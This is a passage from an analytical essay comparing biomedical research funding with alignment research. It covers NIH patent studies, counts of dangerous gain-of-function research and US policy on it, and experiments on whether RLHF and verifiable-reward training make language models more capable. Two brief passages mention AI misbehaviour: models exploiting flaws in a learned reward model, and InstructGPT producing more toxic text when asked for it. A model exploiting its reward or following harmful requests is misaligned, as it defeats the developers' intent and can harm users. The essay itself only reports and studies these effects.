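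Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million produces 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Their method depends on funding windfalls being close to random, and their checks support this. An area's windfall in one year did not predict its funding in the year before or after, and among funded grants near the cut-off, better-ranked ones did not produce noticeably more papers or patents.

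The estimate is imprecise, however. Its standard error is 1.4, so the data are compatible with anything from roughly zero to five patents, and the estimate is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. It also changed during revision, from 3.1 in an early summary to 2.3 in a 2017 version and then 2.7. A simpler comparison that doesn't rely on windfalls gives 3.2 with a much smaller margin of error, but it is more open to the objection that funding goes to research that already looked promising. Together, the estimates make it likely that NIH money causes some patents, but how many is uncertain.

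Many of those patents were in a different disease area from the one the NIH had funded. The windfall method gives 1.4 extra patents per $10 million in the same disease area and 2.2 in others, so about 60% were outside the funded area. The estimate that doesn't use the windfalls gives 2.7 and 2.3, or about 46% outside. Neither pair adds up to the overall estimate, so the split is rough. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of a cancer institute paying for a study of cell division in frog embryos, which might also help people who study ageing or tissue regrowth.

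This is some of the best evidence for the serendipity hypothesis, but it doesn't compare basic with applied research. The economists left out the grants that answered calls for proposals, because special committees judged those, and they leave the effect of more or less targeted research for future work.

### The research behind new drugs

Tracing finished drugs back to the research behind them makes the basic share look much larger. In *Contribution of NIH funding to new drug approvals 2010–2016*, Cleary, Beierlein and colleagues (2018) began with the 210 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in those years. They searched a database of medical papers for each drug and for its target, the molecule in the body that the drug acts on, then looked up which NIH grants had funded the papers. They counted a year of grant funding as applied if it led to a paper about the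 drug, and as basic if it led only to papers about the target.

The NIH funded research on each of the 210 drugs or its target. This research cost $115 billion between 2000 and 2016, about a fifth of the NIH's budget. Of these drugs, 84 were the first to work in a new way, and research connected with them cost $64.6 billion, 89% of which was spent on research into their targets. In a later paper, *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs*, Ledley and Cleary (2023) give a figure of more than $187 billion for the 356 drugs approved from 2010 to 2019.

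These totals show that new drugs draw on a large body of basic research, but they can't show that a dollar of basic research does more than a dollar of applied research. A search for a drug's target finds all the NIH-funded research on that molecule, including work that no drug developer used. It leaves out research on molecules that received just as much funding but never led to a drug. The NIH also spends more than half of its money on basic research, so we would expect basic research to make up a large share of the totals.

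When companies looked for a drug against a known target, research on the target came before research on the drug, as Bush would have predicted. When they found a drug by watching its effects on cells or animals, the order was reversed.

Cleary and colleagues also object that patent studies favour applied work, because an invention has to be useful to be patented. If they are right, the near tie that Li and colleagues found understates the value of basic research. But the objection is weaker for this study because Li and colleagues mostly counted the papers that patents cite, and a paper doesn't have to be useful in the legal sense to be cited.

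In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy explains how he and three co-authors responded in 2025 to calls for a 40% budget cut. They identified the 40% of past grants with the worst review scores, which a smaller NIH would have turned down. More than half of the new drugs they examined had patents citing research from at least one of these grants. This seems to support Bush's view that nobody can predict which research will succeed.

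However, a single citation is an easy test to meet, because a drug's patents may cite so many papers that almost any large group of grants would turn up among them. Only about 12% of the drugs depended on the threatened grants for a quarter of the research their patents cited, according to Sampat, one of the co-authors. He also describes a 2015 study by Li and Leila Agha in which grants with better review scores produced more papers, citations and patents, even after allowing for the applicants' prestige. So reviewers can partly predict how productive a grant will be, but their scores don't measure the separate skill of predicting who will use the results.

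### The wartime programme and other tests of steering

The work of the wartime Committee on Medical Research is the main case of firmly directed medical research, whereas the NIH later gave scientists more freedom. In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat (2025) collected data on all of the committee's research contracts and followed the fields it had supported into peacetime.

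Gross and Sampat found mixed results during the war but a large effect after it. Research grew quickly in the areas the committee had supported, especially in new subjects. The programme also later led to new drugs and pushed American drug companies toward science-based methods of drug discovery. They conclude that coordinated work on practical problems can have lasting effects on science, which challenges the "linear model" in which basic research comes first and applications follow.

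This only somewhat weakens the medical argument for a hands-off funder, because the committee chose urgent problems, and some of those fields might have grown quickly without it. The committee also paid for some fundamental research, so its record is better evidence for mission-oriented funding than for applied research. Sampat calls the programme "one data point" and notes that hardly anyone has measured the effects of later targeted efforts such as the War on Cancer.

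A committee that reviewed the NIH in 1955 drew the opposite lesson. It argued that planning can produce a weapon, but that a cure may depend on an accidental discovery by someone working alone.

Smaller comparisons, which Sampat also reviews, add a little more evidence. In 2020, Kyle Myers found that grants awarded through NIH calls for proposals were more productive than grants for scientists' own ideas, but the advantage disappeared once he allowed for differences between scientists and fields. In 2011, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared NIH-funded scientists with similar ones supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that backs people for longer periods and lets them change direction. The Hughes scientists produced more novel and more highly cited papers, but also more papers that fell short of the scientists' own earlier work. Freedom may not have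 been the only cause, since the institute also gives its scientists detailed feedback.

Taken at face value, the biomedical grant and patent records show that basic research is about as useful as applied research, and that its uses are often unexpected. This supports a modest version of the argument that alignment funders have borrowed from biomedicine, but it doesn't show that a funder must avoid naming a problem to solve.

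### Harm is missing from the records

All of these studies measure only the useful results of research, not the harm. Li and colleagues treat a patent as a good outcome and a patent on an approved drug as a better one. Counting patents on approved drugs leaves out dangerous products, because the FDA approves a drug only after judging it safe and effective. Cleary and colleagues also start with approved drugs, and the unplanned effects they mention from research on drug targets are new kinds of drugs, diagnostic tests and devices.

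The economists discuss what their figures miss, but the omissions they have in mind are almost all further benefits. Azoulay and colleagues warn that they may have greatly underestimated the value of NIH funding because they ignore research that improves medical practice or healthy behaviour without leading to a patent. Their one point in the other direction, made in a footnote, is that some medical technologies cost so much to adopt that society gains far less than the manufacturer does. Sampat, too, wants better measures of health benefits. He comes closest to the subject of danger when discussing red tape, where he mentions that security rules may slow medical research and still serve national security.

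In the formula $V = b - r\,d$, these studies measure part of the benefit $b$ but not the harm $r\,d$. They also do not measure the chance that a project causes a disaster. Suppose a scientist published a way to make a virus spread more easily. The grant would count as a success if a vaccine company cited the paper in a patent, and as zero if nobody cited it. No grant could score below zero, even if people used its results to cause harm.

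Counting only benefits is a sensible shortcut for most of medicine. Researchers who study heart valves don't need to track catastrophes, and even a complete record of harm might barely change the average if the dangerous work is confined to a few areas such as pathogen research. But because the medical evidence leaves out harm, an alignment funder can't use it to decide how to weigh benefits against spillover. RLHF could score very well in an equally careful study of alignment grants that counted only useful results, even if the technique had done more harm by speeding up AI than good by making it safer.

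### When the results land somewhere else

The finding that so much research pays off outside its own field depends heavily on this omission. Take the windfall estimates of 1.4 patents in the funded disease area and 2.2 elsewhere. If a patent in the funded area is worth 1 and a patent elsewhere is worth $w$ on average, then $10 million buys

$$1.4 + 2.2\,w$$

In medicine $w$ is probably close to 1, because a treatment for diabetes is about as welcome as a treatment for cancer. The total is then 3.6, most of it from unplanned uses. The case for loose steering is that a cancer institute that rejected every project without an obvious link to cancer could lose many of these benefits, and patients as a whole would be worse off.

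If unplanned uses are worthless, the total falls to 1.4, and a lot of the funded research does nothing for the funder's purpose. If $w$ falls below about −0.64, the unplanned uses do more harm than the planned ones do good. The citation pattern that justified a hands-off approach would then be a reason for the funder to take more care.

The studies could hardly have found a low $w$, because of what they count as "elsewhere". Azoulay and colleagues searched only patents for chemicals, drugs and other medical inventions, and only those that cite at least one paper in the medical database, so "elsewhere" usually means another disease. The figures would not include uses of a finding outside medicine, or its use by a secret weapons programme, which would have no reason to publish a patent.

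For alignment research, "elsewhere" includes work that makes AI more capable, so the medical value of $w$ does not apply. There is also no reason to expect the same 60% of results to fall outside the field.

Even a clearly negative $w$ would favour applied work only if basic research spread further than applied research. That is plausible, but none of these studies measured it. Li and colleagues found that companies cite basic and applied research at similar rates, but did not report how far each spreads beyond its original field.

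In the Howard Hughes comparison, the institute's scientists had both more great successes and more disappointments. Medical funders can usually accept that trade because a disappointing paper loses them little more than the grant, while the gains from a success have no such limit. In alignment, a result that advances capabilities could do much more damage than the loss of the grant. A funder who gives researchers more freedom would then have to weigh the extra breakthroughs against larger possible losses.

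## Counts of biomedical research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Patents can't show how often medical research does harm, but microbiologists and government officials have tried to count dangerous research on pathogens directly. They chose pathogens because making a virus or bacterium worse is the most obvious way for medical research to make a disease worse. Their totals are small, whether they count papers, grant proposals or suspended grants. The exact numbers depend on which research is considered dangerous, and experts often disagree about that.

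### What the US government calls dangerous

In genetics, "gain of function" is a common term for a genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The term usually has nothing to do with epidemics. For example, a mutation that makes a human cell divide too fast is a gain of function.

US policy is about a much smaller category, dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) gives the definition from an executive order that the White House issued in May 2025. To qualify, research on a disease-causing agent or a toxin must seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes:

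1. The agent does more harm.
2. Immunity or a vaccine works less well against it.
3. It resists a useful drug or other treatment, or becomes harder to detect.
4. It survives better, or spreads more easily.
5. It can infect different species or tissues.
6. People become more susceptible to it.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

The research must also be capable of having significant consequences for society. Without that condition, the list would cover a lot of routine laboratory work. For example, making baker's yeast resistant to a fungicide to study how resistance arises arguably fits the third item, though nobody expects the yeast to cause an epidemic.

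### A search of the scientific literature

Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, searched PubMed, the main database of medical papers, for titles and abstracts containing "gain of function". Removing duplicates and very short abstracts left 20,099 papers. They used word lists to class 14,750 of these as harmless, because the abstracts contained terms such as "cancer" or "embryo" but none for microbes. They checked the remaining titles by hand, with help from software that picked out the names of organisms and diseases, and then reviewed the abstracts of the papers that still looked as if they might be dangerous.

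| Stage | Papers | Share of the 20,099 |
|---|---|---|
| Left after the word lists | 5,346 | 27% |
| Appeared dangerous by the seven outcomes | 145 | 0.7% |
| Of those, reported experiments | 86 | 0.4% |
| Of those, not about drug resistance | 39 | 0.2% |
| Of those, met the criteria on closer reading | 15 | 0.07% |

The first 59 papers excluded, which took the count from 145 to 86, were reviews, commentaries and policy papers. The next 47 excluded were experiments on drug resistance. In 42 of them, scientists studied microbes that were already resistant, most often *Candida*, a yeast that infects people. In the other five, they produced or selected for resistance themselves. These five arguably belong in the final count, which would raise it from 15 to 20.

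None of the viruses or bacteria in the final 15 papers is a "select agent", the US term for pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to health. Godbold and colleagues judged papers by the seven outcomes, so some of the 15 might also fail to meet the government's further condition about consequences for society.

Most of the 20,099 papers are about human genes and could never have qualified, so percentages of that total can mislead. A stricter comparison would use only the 2,491 abstracts that mention a microbe, which would make the 145 papers about 6% of the total and the 15 about 0.6%. Both are still shares of papers that use a particular phrase, and scientists who do dangerous work mostly don't use it.

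Since 2005, Godbold and colleagues have kept a separate collection of research on genetic sequences that help microbes cause disease, for projects that screen orders of synthetic DNA. The collection included 62 papers in which scientists had tested such a sequence in a different microbe. Most of these met the definition of dangerous research, but only 12 of the 62 used "gain of function" in the title or abstract, so a search for the phrase would have missed the other 50. Godbold and colleagues acknowledge that the word lists and the manual review may have missed more.

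Nobody knows the true total, but it would have to be enormous to make up more than a small share of biomedical research. PubMed lists tens of millions of papers. Even if 15,000 of them described work that makes pathogens more dangerous, a thousand times the number that remained after the screening, they would make up less than 0.1% of the database.

Dangerous papers are rare, but they can still be hard to recognise. Godbold and colleagues described 22 virus papers that three reviewers had voted on, and the reviewers disagreed about seven. In one case the altered virus did not suppress the immune response, and two reviewers thought the work did not qualify. The third thought it did, because the scientists seemed to have expected the virus to suppress the response. These reviewers were experienced and could see the results, whereas a funder has to decide from a proposal, before anyone knows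 the results.

### Projects that the government reviewed

The lowest official count is four, the number of projects that went through a special review by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) under a framework adopted in 2017. The review covered proposals involving "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen is one that could probably spread out of control and make many people seriously ill or kill them. It counts as enhanced if someone has made it more transmissible or more virulent. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from the department's preparedness office (ASPR), lists every project that was reviewed.

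In about seven years, the department approved enhanced-pathogen research in two of the four projects. Both were on how bird flu spreads, and the NIH had begun funding them before 2014, when the government paused some gain-of-function experiments. Reviewers accepted both in 2018 after recommending changes, and found no safer method that would answer the same questions equally well. They turned down the enhanced-pathogen part of a large influenza project referred in 2019, and the NIH funded the rest. The last project, referred in 2024, was mainly enhanced-pathogen research, and the NIH funded none of it.

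NIH officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving certain dangerous agents and toxins from December 2017 to June 2024 (*High Risk Research*, 2026). These are the 15 agents and toxins named in the government's rules on dual-use research. The four referrals over the whole period equal at most 2% of a single year's total.

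That comparison is rough. The larger figure counts projects by the agent they use, and most of them may do nothing to make that agent more dangerous. The list of 15 might also omit a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Adding up the yearly figures could count the same project more than once, since a project can run for several years.

The figure of four also depends on officials' judgment about which projects to refer. In 2023, GAO recommended that the department develop standard terms so that officials would identify enhanced pathogens consistently. The department had not done so by December 2025. At the NIH's infectious disease institute, applicants whose work might need the special review could instead change or remove the risky part. A project made safer this way would not be among the four. A low count could therefore mean that the rules were working or that officials were missing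 cases.

The counts also omit private research. GAO has long wanted a single body to assess the combined risk from all laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, including privately funded ones, but the government has not created one.

### The grants suspended in 2025

The 2025 executive order led to a much larger count. Agencies had to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready, and the NIH began doing so in June. According to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, the NIH had suspended more than 40 awards by July, and its deputy director, Matthew Memoli, wrote a letter flagging another 172 for possible suspension.

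The suspended and flagged awards together number more than 212. The records that Li and colleagues used to trace patents contain about 13,000 NIH grants for each year from 1980 to 2007. The suspended awards equal about 0.3% of one year's grants, and the suspended and flagged awards together equal about 1.6%. Their share of all active grants would be smaller, since most grants last several years.

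Even 1.6% may overstate the danger, because a flagged grant was only a possible case. In a statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH said that its director's office had asked staff for every project that might fall under the definition, but staff listed only those they judged to meet it. The NIH called this inappropriate, and Memoli ordered a temporary pause for the full list. In a less sympathetic account, Treatment Action Group cites the Washington Post and says that Memoli added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's own reviewers considered safe.

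At least 22 of the suspended awards, about half, were for tuberculosis research. NIH officials had flagged 12 of these under the outcome about drug resistance. Treatment Action Group says most of the tuberculosis studies used common methods to find out how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and that some were meant to weaken it. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so stopping this work could do harm too.

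The group has an interest in restoring the grants, and a resistant strain of a deadly disease would be dangerous if it escaped. But its complaint fits what Godbold and colleagues found. More than half of their 86 experimental papers were about drug resistance, and nearly all of those were about resistance that already existed. Counting every study of resistance as dangerous would therefore raise the total a lot while adding few studies that could lead to a pandemic.

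The suspensions alarmed other scientists as well. In ASM (2025), a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology warned that they would make it harder to develop treatments and diagnostic tests. Reason (2025) reports that some critics of gain-of-function research were instead disappointed that the executive order did not ban federal funding immediately, although Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long opposed such research, called the order a major step.

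### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The United States Government's (2026) new policy, dated July 20 and released a week later, separates research that agencies may not fund from research they may fund after a review.

| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, and could seriously harm society | Prohibited |
| Could potentially lead to one of the outcomes, and could seriously harm society | Allowed if an independent body reviews it and recommends it |
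| Takes place in a "country of concern", or abroad with institutions or individuals of concern | Prohibited |
| Could pose a threat and takes place in another country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's oversight |

The review is stricter than the one it replaces. Under the 2017 framework, officials could approve the creation of an enhanced pathogen if they thought the benefits justified the risk, as they did for the two bird flu projects. Now reviewers must make sure that a project isn't dangerous gain-of-function research. Scientists must submit a plan for changing the experiment, which the United States Government says is not a way to get permission for dangerous work.

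The policy also covers far more organisms than the older dual-use rules, which applied to 15 agents and toxins. The new definition can apply to any biological agent, including mirror organisms, which don't exist yet. Developing essential medical products remains legal, and so does purely computational work unless it involves a country or organisation of concern.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virology, approves of the policy and reads it as a ban on experiments like two from 2012, which showed that bird flu could become able to spread through the air between mammals. He also likes that it treats borderline cases separately, because no list can anticipate everything biologists will do.

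ASM (2026) worries about those borderline cases. The society calls the definitions broad and the difference between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" research ambiguous. For example, the government can't fund a tuberculosis study that has a "substantial risk" of producing a resistant strain that could seriously harm society. If the study only "could potentially" produce such a strain, it can go to review. If experts would consider that outcome highly unlikely, the study may face neither the funding ban nor review.

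The United States Government tries to clarify what serious harm means with examples, such as a surge of patients that leaves hospitals unable to function, or large trade losses in farming. These examples help with extreme cases, but a tuberculosis researcher can't tell from them how likely such a surge has to be.

Scientists who fail to recognise and report dangerous research can lose their current funding and be barred from more for up to five years. Reviewers may also audit up to a quarter of applicants' declarations that their research is safe. This gives scientists a reason to report doubtful cases, but also to avoid the subject. Godbold and colleagues think that uncertainty about the definition is probably already discouraging proposals on how pathogens spread and cause disease. They suggest that clearer descriptions of what particular microbial genes do would help everyone apply the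 rules consistently.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged grants on hold until the agencies had written detailed rules and set up the review body. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November 2026 as the planned date for the policy to take effect.

### The record of accidents

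None of these counts includes any actual harm. To look for harm, GAO reviewed 11 publications and seven biosecurity reports and interviewed eight experts chosen for their range of views. Neither the documents nor seven of the experts identified an illness, outbreak or pandemic that had definitely resulted from gain-of-function research of concern. The eighth expert said that such research had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt".

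That is a good record, but it can't prove that the risk is small. If $N$ projects each run for a year and none causes a disaster, statisticians can put a rough upper limit on the chance of disaster per project per year:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The upper limit is the highest chance of a disaster per project-year that would still leave at least a 5% probability of seeing no disasters. The NIH's 200 to 300 projects a year, over six and a half years, come to 1,300 to 1,950 project-years. If none of them caused a disaster, the upper limit is between 1 in 430 and 1 in 650.

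So the record is compatible with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 for each project. If the disaster were a pandemic that killed ten million people, that would mean 10,000 expected deaths per project per year. The true risk may be thousands of times lower, and for most of these projects it surely is, because they don't make a pathogen more contagious. But a few do. By the formula for rare disasters, four such projects could outweigh thousands of harmless ones, and a clean record over so few projects is almost no evidence about their risk.

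Scientists who support the research acknowledge that it carries risks. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023), in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern (GOFROC)*, report on a workshop of people with differing views. The participants agreed that such work is a very small fraction of biological research and that it raises legitimate concerns about safety and security. They disagreed about how to weigh the risks, which people can only estimate, against often unforeseeable benefits.

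### The dispute over COVID-19

One confirmed disaster caused by gain-of-function research would completely change the accident record, which is partly why people argue so fiercely about where COVID-19 came from. The virus could have passed to people from wild animals, infected someone through a laboratory or field accident without any scientist having altered it, or escaped after scientists made it more dangerous. Only the third would count as a gain-of-function disaster, though an accident with an unaltered virus would still count against pathogen research in general.

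People who suspect that COVID-19 came from a laboratory point out that the first known outbreak was in Wuhan, home to a virology institute where the NIH had funded research. In 2024, a committee of the US House of Representatives raised the possibility of an accident involving gain-of-function research. According to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*, intelligence agencies in several countries have concluded that a laboratory accident was the likely cause, but the evidence is "far from dispositive".

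Others consider a natural origin for COVID-19 plausible or more likely, and some think suspicion of a lab origin has done damage. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* connects claims about the virus's origin with the 2025 executive order, and argues that the order's terms are so broad officials could use it to stop a high school biology class.

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 may never end. As GAO explains, some genetic changes made in a laboratory can look the same as natural ones, so studying the virus may not reveal its origin. Because a research origin is unproven but remains a serious possibility, a funder can't treat COVID-19 as a proven case of harmful research or assume that such research has never caused a pandemic.

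### How far the medical half of the contrast holds

The claim that biomedical research rarely makes a disease more dangerous is true by number of projects. In every count, the share of work that does so is at most a few per cent, even among papers that mention microbes or grants that involve listed agents. Across all of medicine, the share is far smaller.

The claim is much weaker if it means that biomedical research does little harm in total, because the total depends on a few projects whose risk nobody can measure well. A pandemic caused by one of them could outweigh the benefits of a great deal of successful medicine.

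These projects also tend to be the kind that the case for basic research is meant to protect. The 2012 bird flu experiments were largely an attempt to understand how a virus might evolve, and Treatment Action Group describes the suspended tuberculosis projects as basic science. The main expected benefit is knowledge. Seven of GAO's eight experts said gain-of-function research of concern had advanced the understanding of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments.

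Even so, a medical funder couldn't avoid the danger by moving money to applied research. GAO's examples of research of concern include work on vaccines that spread by themselves through wild animals, to stop diseases such as Ebola before they reach people. This work is applied, and some biosecurity researchers worry that people could misuse it. US officials sort projects by what they might do to a pathogen, largely regardless of whether the scientist wants understanding or a product.

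This kind of sorting easily separates pathogen research from most other medical research, since almost anyone can see that a study of heart valves won't start an epidemic. It is unreliable within pathogen research, where expert reviewers disagreed about a third of the virus papers and NIH staff disagreed with their own leadership about tuberculosis. A funder can therefore apply strict rules only to the small area of pathogen research, but will mistakenly restrict some safe studies there and allow some dangerous ones.

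Some of the danger in that area comes from published findings, as it does in AI. GAO mentions a 2001 mousepox experiment that raised fears that terrorists could use the same approach to make smallpox resist vaccines. But in medicine, findings like this come from a small part of the field, which a funder can usually identify in advance. Whether the same is true of alignment research depends on how many of its techniques make models more capable.

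## Experiments and benchmark studies: does alignment training make models more capable?

AI companies have published several comparisons of the same model before and after RLHF. People liked the answers given after RLHF much better, but scores on standard tests of ability changed far less, and some fell.

### The same model before and after RLHF

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to predict the next word in internet text, so the model often treated a question as a passage to continue. When someone showed it a piece of code and asked what one of the lists was for, it replied with four multiple-choice options.

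In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked the model's own answers to train a reward model. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT, which was the same size as GPT-3, 85% of the time.

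The extra training took little computing power. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a thousand trillion operations per second for a whole day. For the largest InstructGPT, the imitation stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model.

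But InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including two of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), one of common sense (HellaSwag) and one of translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into RLHF, after which InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still did worse on the other three.

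So RLHF made people like the small model's answers more, on customer requests that were mostly for open-ended writing and brainstorming, but it did not make the model as capable as one 100 times larger. Ouyang and colleagues also report that GPT-3 could already do some less common tasks, such as answering questions about code, if the user worded the prompt carefully. GPT-3 got the question about the list right about half the time.

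The comparison with plain GPT-3 also overstates the effect of RLHF, because simpler methods could have produced some of the gains. Raters liked GPT-3 better when its prompt included a few worked examples, better again after the imitation stage, and best after reinforcement learning. A company without RLHF would still have had the first two improvements, so RLHF added only the last one.

InstructGPT was also safer than GPT-3 in some ways. On tasks that required it to use only information from a given text, it made things up about half as often. However, when explicitly asked for toxic text, it produced much more of it than GPT-3 did. Training a model to follow instructions better also makes it better at following harmful ones, unless its developers train it not to.

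A month later, Anthropic published a similar experiment on models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF made the small models much worse on standard tests but improved the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. They called the improvement an "alignment bonus", the opposite of an alignment tax. One possible reason is that the researchers collected the human feedback on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models best.

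Most of this bonus may have come from the models better understanding what sort of answer the tests required. RLHF improved the large models' scores when the prompt contained only the question, but made little difference when it also contained several solved examples. Solved examples show a model what sort of answer to give but teach it few new facts. Since the gain largely disappeared when they were included, RLHF probably helped in the same way.

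Bai and colleagues found a similar effect in programming. They took models that had already learned to code and gave them RLHF on ordinary conversations, with hardly any code in the feedback. The large models then wrote correct programs more often, but the improvement was modest, and a well-chosen prompt improved the original model slightly more than RLHF did.

RLHF had almost no effect on GPT-4's exam performance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's average score on multiple-choice exam questions as 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability to pass exams came mainly from its original training. However, RLHF made the model much less well calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure of its answers, and GPT-4 came close to this before RLHF.

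Both companies wanted to show that alignment doesn't have to reduce performance, so they had some reason to look for gains. That makes it easier to believe that the gains were as small as they reported. But multiple-choice exams are a narrow measure. Ngo claimed that RLHF helps models carry out tasks coherently, and a model doesn't need to stay coherent for long to pick a letter.

### How usefulness can rise while ability stays the same

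The disagreement between raters and exams is partly about what it means to say that a model "can" do something. It might mean that the model succeeds on the first try, or that it succeeds with the best possible prompt, or that it succeeds at least once in many tries. Researchers often use the last of these. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance that it solves it at least once in $k$ tries is

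$$1-(1-p)^k$$

They average this over all the problems in a test and call the result pass@k.

Suppose a model occasionally solves both problems on a test, A and B, and after training it usually solves A but never solves B.

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average score, one try | Average score, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

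Training raised the model's one-try score more than sevenfold but halved its 256-try score. The one-try score matters to someone asking a chatbot for advice, who sees one answer and can't easily tell whether it is right. The 256-try score matters to a company that can check answers automatically, because it could run the untrained model 256 times and keep whichever answer passes.

On long tasks, drawing out an ability the model already had is a capability gain, and so counts as spillover. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time. Training that only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do may therefore let it finish jobs that it rarely finished before, including dangerous ones.

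### Training on checkable answers

Most of the recent research on this question is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not RLHF. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, distinguishes the two methods by the source of the reward. In RLHF, the reward comes from a model that has learned what people prefer. With verifiable rewards, it comes from a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem or by running tests on code. A checking program takes little compute and gives the same result every time, while a learned reward model is an approximation whose flaws the trained model can exploit. But no program can check whether advice is helpful, so developers still need human preferences for that.

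The two methods are closely related. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the newer one as keeping the RLHF objective and replacing the reward model. In the formula for RLHF given earlier, $R(x)$ becomes 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and developers may leave out the penalty for moving away from the original model. This similarity doesn't prove that the idea for the newer method spilled over from alignment research. Developers might have thought of it without RLHF, because both methods often use PPO, a general-purpose algorithm for reinforcement learning, and rewarding a machine for correct answers is an obvious thing to do with such an algorithm.

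Developers train on checkable answers to make models better at maths and programming, so a gain from this method is not evidence that learning from human preferences makes models more capable. The studies are still useful because they test, with better measurements than anyone had in 2022, whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or mostly draws out abilities it already had.

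In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try at each problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On one maths test, for instance, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. These results roughly resemble those of the invented model in the table.

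Yue and colleagues checked whether the original model, with hundreds of tries, might just be guessing the right number without solving the problem. They read its working on the hardest questions in a school maths test. It had reached the right answer on 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results, because code has to pass a whole set of tests.

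Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models find correct solutions more efficiently but did not give them fundamentally new ways of reasoning. They attributed this failure to the methods in use at the time, and thought that training on a larger scale, or letting models interact with an environment over many turns, might go further. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger model did extend what it could solve.

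A later experiment traced the gain to individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models write in. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter model and its trained version side by side on 120 problems from a difficult American maths competition. The original model wrote the solution, but wherever the two models' first choices for the next token differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice.

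| How the model wrote its answers | Problems solved on one try | Share of the gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 10.0% | none |
| Original model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Original model, with about 4% of tokens from the trained one | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | all |

The second row is the clearest evidence that training draws out abilities the model already has. The word "Alright" contains no information about any maths problem, so a model that does better after writing it must already have had the ability to do better. The word apparently leads the model to write in a more careful style.

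The third row can be read in two ways. The original model may already have had most of the necessary skill, since it wrote 96% of the solution. Or the ability that matters may be knowing what to do at the few decisive points. A weak chess player might start winning with a grandmaster's advice on two moves in every fifty, but nobody would say the player had the skill all along. Zhang and colleagues also found that making the original model favour its own most likely answers did not reproduce the gain on the competition problems. With 16 tries per problem, the trained model was still ahead, at 40% to 30%.

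The debate isn't settled. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues, as its title suggests. Most of the detailed experiments also use models far smaller than the leading ones, because outside researchers can afford to retrain only small models.

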